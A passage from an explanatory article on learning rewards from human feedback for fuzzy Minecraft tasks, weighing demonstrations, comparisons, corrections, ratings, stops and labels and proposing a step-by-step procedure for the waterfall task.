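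If people can choose which kind of feedback to give, their choice is also evidence of what they want. Jeon and colleagues simulated a person who could either correct a robot's path near lava or switch the robot off. A learner that considered why the person chose one over the other ruled out more possible reward functions than a learner that ignored the choice. Similarly, someone who stops a Minecraft agent when they could easily have steered it may think that no small correction would save the attempt. Considering the choice doesn't help if people pick the kind of feedback at random.

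### Objections to each kind

Mirror learned to make waterfalls from 97 hours of recorded demonstrations. The cloned baseline completed none with the same recordings, which is the best argument against demonstrations, but Mirror's success makes that failure a reason to change the learning method before recording more.

A set of 112 comparisons between Minecraft videos would be very small for training a reward model, since even the simple robot tasks of 2017 took 700 comparisons between short clips. Asking several questions about each pair helps, but the answers aren't independent, so 1,020 answers about 112 pairs provide less information than one answer about each of 1,020 pairs would.

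Corrections are hard to interpret because one movement changes many things at once. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) gives the example of a person dragging a robot arm away from a laptop. The arm also moves away from the edge of the table, takes a longer path and changes its posture, and a learner may take any of these changes as the reason for the correction. When a cup stood next to the laptop, none of the paper's models could learn from such corrections that only the laptop mattered.

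Ngui and colleagues address this by replaying the same movement while the person changes the scene. If moving the laptop makes the movement acceptable, the laptop must have been the problem, and one of their models learned this. In Minecraft, a person might remove a tree from the view instead of moving the agent. The researchers produced all the examples themselves, so it is not yet known whether ordinary users would find this natural. They plan a user study.

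Ratings did well in the simulated comparison of six kinds of feedback, but the simulated judge always divided the true reward into the same ten bands. The result is therefore weak evidence that ratings would work as well with people, whose standards may shift. A team that uses ratings should show its judges the same few example videos before each session.

Stopping the agent gives it little information about what to do, so stops suit tasks with a clear danger, such as damaging the village, better than tasks such as choosing a view. Labels don't show what people want, but they are quick to collect and helped both BASALT winners recognise when to act. A written description leaves gaps, but it takes minutes to write and rules out most wrong behaviour at once, so a team should write one whatever else it collects.

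### A procedure for a new fuzzy task

The following plan uses the waterfall task as its example. The hours are rough guesses, and nobody has tested the plan as a whole.

1. **Write the description and try it out.** Ask two people to judge a few attempts using it. If they disagree about what counts as success, clarify the description. Then check whether an existing agent can already follow it.
2. **Record about two hours of demonstrations in varied worlds.** That gives about 86 waterfalls. If nobody can do the task, start with comparisons of short clips instead.
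3. **Train an agent to copy them and watch ten attempts.** This takes at most 50 minutes with a five-minute limit. Look for the step where the attempts go wrong.
4. **Fix missing skills before asking about taste.** If the agent never pours its water, comparisons of its pictures are pointless. Label the moments when it should pour, let people take over at that point, or write a script if the step is easy to describe.
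5. **Switch to comparisons once most pairs have a clear winner.** Five or six hours buy about 60 to 70 comparisons of complete attempts. Collect them in several rounds as the agent improves, ask about location and picture separately, and choose pairs that differ where the demonstrations disagree.
6. **Keep the last hour for a test.** Ask people who haven't given any training feedback to compare the final agent with the one that only copied demonstrations. An hour allows about 12 comparisons. If there are no draws, the final agent should win at least 10, which would happen only 2 per cent of the time if the two were equally good.
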